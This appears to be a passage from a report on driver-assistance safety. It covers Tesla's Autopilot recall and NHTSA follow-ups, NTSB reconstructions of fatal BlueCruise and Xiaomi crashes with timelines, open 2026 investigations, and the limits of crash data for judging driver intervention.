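NHTSA concluded that Autopilot steered well enough to encourage drivers to trust it but had weak checks on the driver. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

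The remedy was a software update intended to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. According to Teslarati, it added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising the car would lose access to Autosteer. These measures mainly address drivers who do nothing. A clearer display could also help a driver notice an accidental override, but it wouldn't prevent the push on the wheel that caused it.

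By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether drivers became more attentive.

On the day NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened a follow-up, RQ24-009, to assess whether the recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the recall update, and mentions concerns from preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made related changes outside the recall.

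Twenty crashes occurred after the update, so it did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether such crashes became rarer would require knowing how far people drove with the updated system. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, so the inquiry is probably still open.

Misuse appears to have continued. In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act after NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers block the cabin camera or wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The videos don't show how common this is or how the cars eventually responded.

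### The last seconds before three fatal crashes

Detailed crash records can show whether a driver received a warning, when they responded and how much time was left before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed two crashes from 2024 that involved Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night. In a third crash, in March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks near Tongling, China, and three students died.

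The Ford figures come from NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Xiaomi times come from company data that Gizmochina (2025) reproduced.

| | Ford, San Antonio | Ford, Philadelphia | Xiaomi, Tongling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed before the warning or impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h | 116 km/h |
| Clear view of the hazard | About 12 s | About 5 s at most | Not established |
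| Last recorded alert about attention | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact | Earlier in the journey |
| Obstacle warning | Not recorded | Requested in the last 0.2 s | About 2 to 4 s before impact |
| Driver's first braking or steering | None | None | About 1 s after the warning |
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h | 97 km/h |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. He received alerts to look back at the road 29 s and 8 s before impact. In the last 5 s, he mostly looked at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 s at a time. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead in that period at no more than 0.4 s in one passage and about 1 s in another. His last look at the road lasted 0.2 s.

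That was long enough to reset Ford's 5 s distraction timer, so the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout the last 5 s and gave no further alert. UN Regulation 171 sets the same minimum duration for a look at the road. The NTSB wants Ford to monitor accumulated short distractions, which would have been more likely to catch this pattern.

In Philadelphia, the driver's eyes pointed forward throughout the last 5 s, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph from the cabin camera shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was about twice the legal limit. She was also travelling 27 mph (43 km/h) over the speed limit. At the speed limit, she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for 7.9 s instead of about 5 s. The actual time may have been even shorter, because a car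 ahead of her may have hidden the stopped car before swerving out of the way.

The BlueCruise cars did not brake either. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), to avoid braking for signs and bridges by mistake. Ford's manual did not state this limit. Ford also did not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at such speeds in the dark. The failure was foreseeable, but drivers had to notice it without an alert and had not been told exactly when to expect it.

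The Xiaomi driver responded before the crash. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. At 22:44:24, it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. A second later, the driver took control, turned the wheel 22° to the left and braked at 31%. The next entry shows the wheel 1° to the right and braking at 38%. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28.

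The driver took over within about a second, which is fast compared with the simulator experiments, but the car slowed by only 19 km/h between the warning and the impact. From 116 km/h, a car needs roughly 90 m to stop if the driver waits a second and then brakes at 9 m/s². This car travelled about 59 m after the warning if the impact came 2 s later, and about 118 m if it came 4 s later. The published times are too coarse to show whether full braking could have stopped it. Full braking would still have made the impact speed much lower, so this crash shows that a driver can take over quickly without correcting adequately.

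Xiaomi supplied the timeline to the police and had an obvious interest in how people interpreted it. AFP (2025) reported that the company would cooperate with the police investigation. The published entries do not show when the driver first saw the roadworks, or whether the car could have warned the driver earlier.

### Cases from 2026 that remain open

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, killing someone inside. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit, and it went straight on where the road ended.

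The pedal data show that the driver's input overrode the automation, but not why he pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, though the system was Full Self-Driving. His phone contained old searches about the system not being aggressive enough, but these don't show whether he pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious. Fortune (2026) took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable inference about the acceleration, but the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in July.

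Most drivers in the experiment by Paula and colleagues failed to use the accelerator to override unwanted braking. The Texas crash shows the opposite risk, in which the car responds to an input that no careful driver would make. Making the accelerator easier to use as an override could help drivers stop unwanted braking, but it could also make crashes like the one in Texas more likely.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, whose devices add lane centering and speed control to cars from other manufacturers. TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that more than 30,000 cars have these devices. NHTSA knew of five crashes involving the devices or the company's openpilot software. Two of the crashes reportedly killed three people in total, and some of the cars reportedly hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane.

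This resembles the frontal crashes in the Autopilot inquiry, but the causes may differ. NHTSA has not found a defect, and the reports don't show whether the drivers received a warning or tried to intervene. Five crashes are also too few to compare comma.ai with Autopilot.

NHTSA is also examining whether Full Self-Driving warns drivers too late when camera visibility is poor. In March 2026, the agency upgraded its inquiry, which covers 3.2 million Teslas. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is still investigating whether these failures amount to a safety defect across the fleet.

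### What crash data leave out

Even serious crashes can leave incomplete records. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise data and camera images recorded nothing about the crash. Data that the car sent separately to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, the module worked but stored only 2 s of data from before the impact, too little to show when the car ahead had changed lanes. Investigators also needed Ford's help and a special tool to read some of the data.

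US rules require event data recorders to store basic data such as speed and braking, but not whether Level 2 automation was on. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds without adding automation data. The NTSB has called for automation data since 2017, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding it to the requirements.

A carmaker may not know that a crash has happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, but usually only when an airbag or a similar safety device deploys. NHTSA calculates that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police.

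Companies differ in how readily they can find out about crashes, which distorts comparisons between brands. NHTSA requires certain companies to report specified crashes if Level 2 automation was on at the time or within the previous 30 s. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla may have had more crashes, but it was also far better able to find out about them. NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes.

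Crash investigations leave out the errors that drivers successfully corrected, which is the most important omission for judging driver intervention. Suppose two car models each have ten crashes after steering errors. In the first model, the automation made 1,000 errors and drivers corrected 990. In the second, it made 100 errors and drivers corrected 90. The crash reports look the same, although drivers corrected 99% of errors in the first model and 90% in the second. The first model needs more reliable automation, while the second may need better warnings or an easier override.

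The same problem limits the Autopilot findings. In the frontal crashes, 82% of drivers braked late or not at all, but this figure can't be applied to all Autopilot users, because drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and never entered the data.

To compare crash rates, researchers also need to know how far similar drivers travel on similar roads with and without the automation. People use Level 2 heavily on motorways, where crashes per kilometre are relatively rare, so a low crash rate may reflect the road rather than the automation. An IIHS study that the NTSB cites came closer to a fair comparison. It matched Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 features against the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, and adjusted for factors such as headlight quality. The Level 2 cars showed no additional reduction in crashes. The study compared cars by the features they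 had, so it can't show what happened while the automation was steering or how well drivers corrected it.
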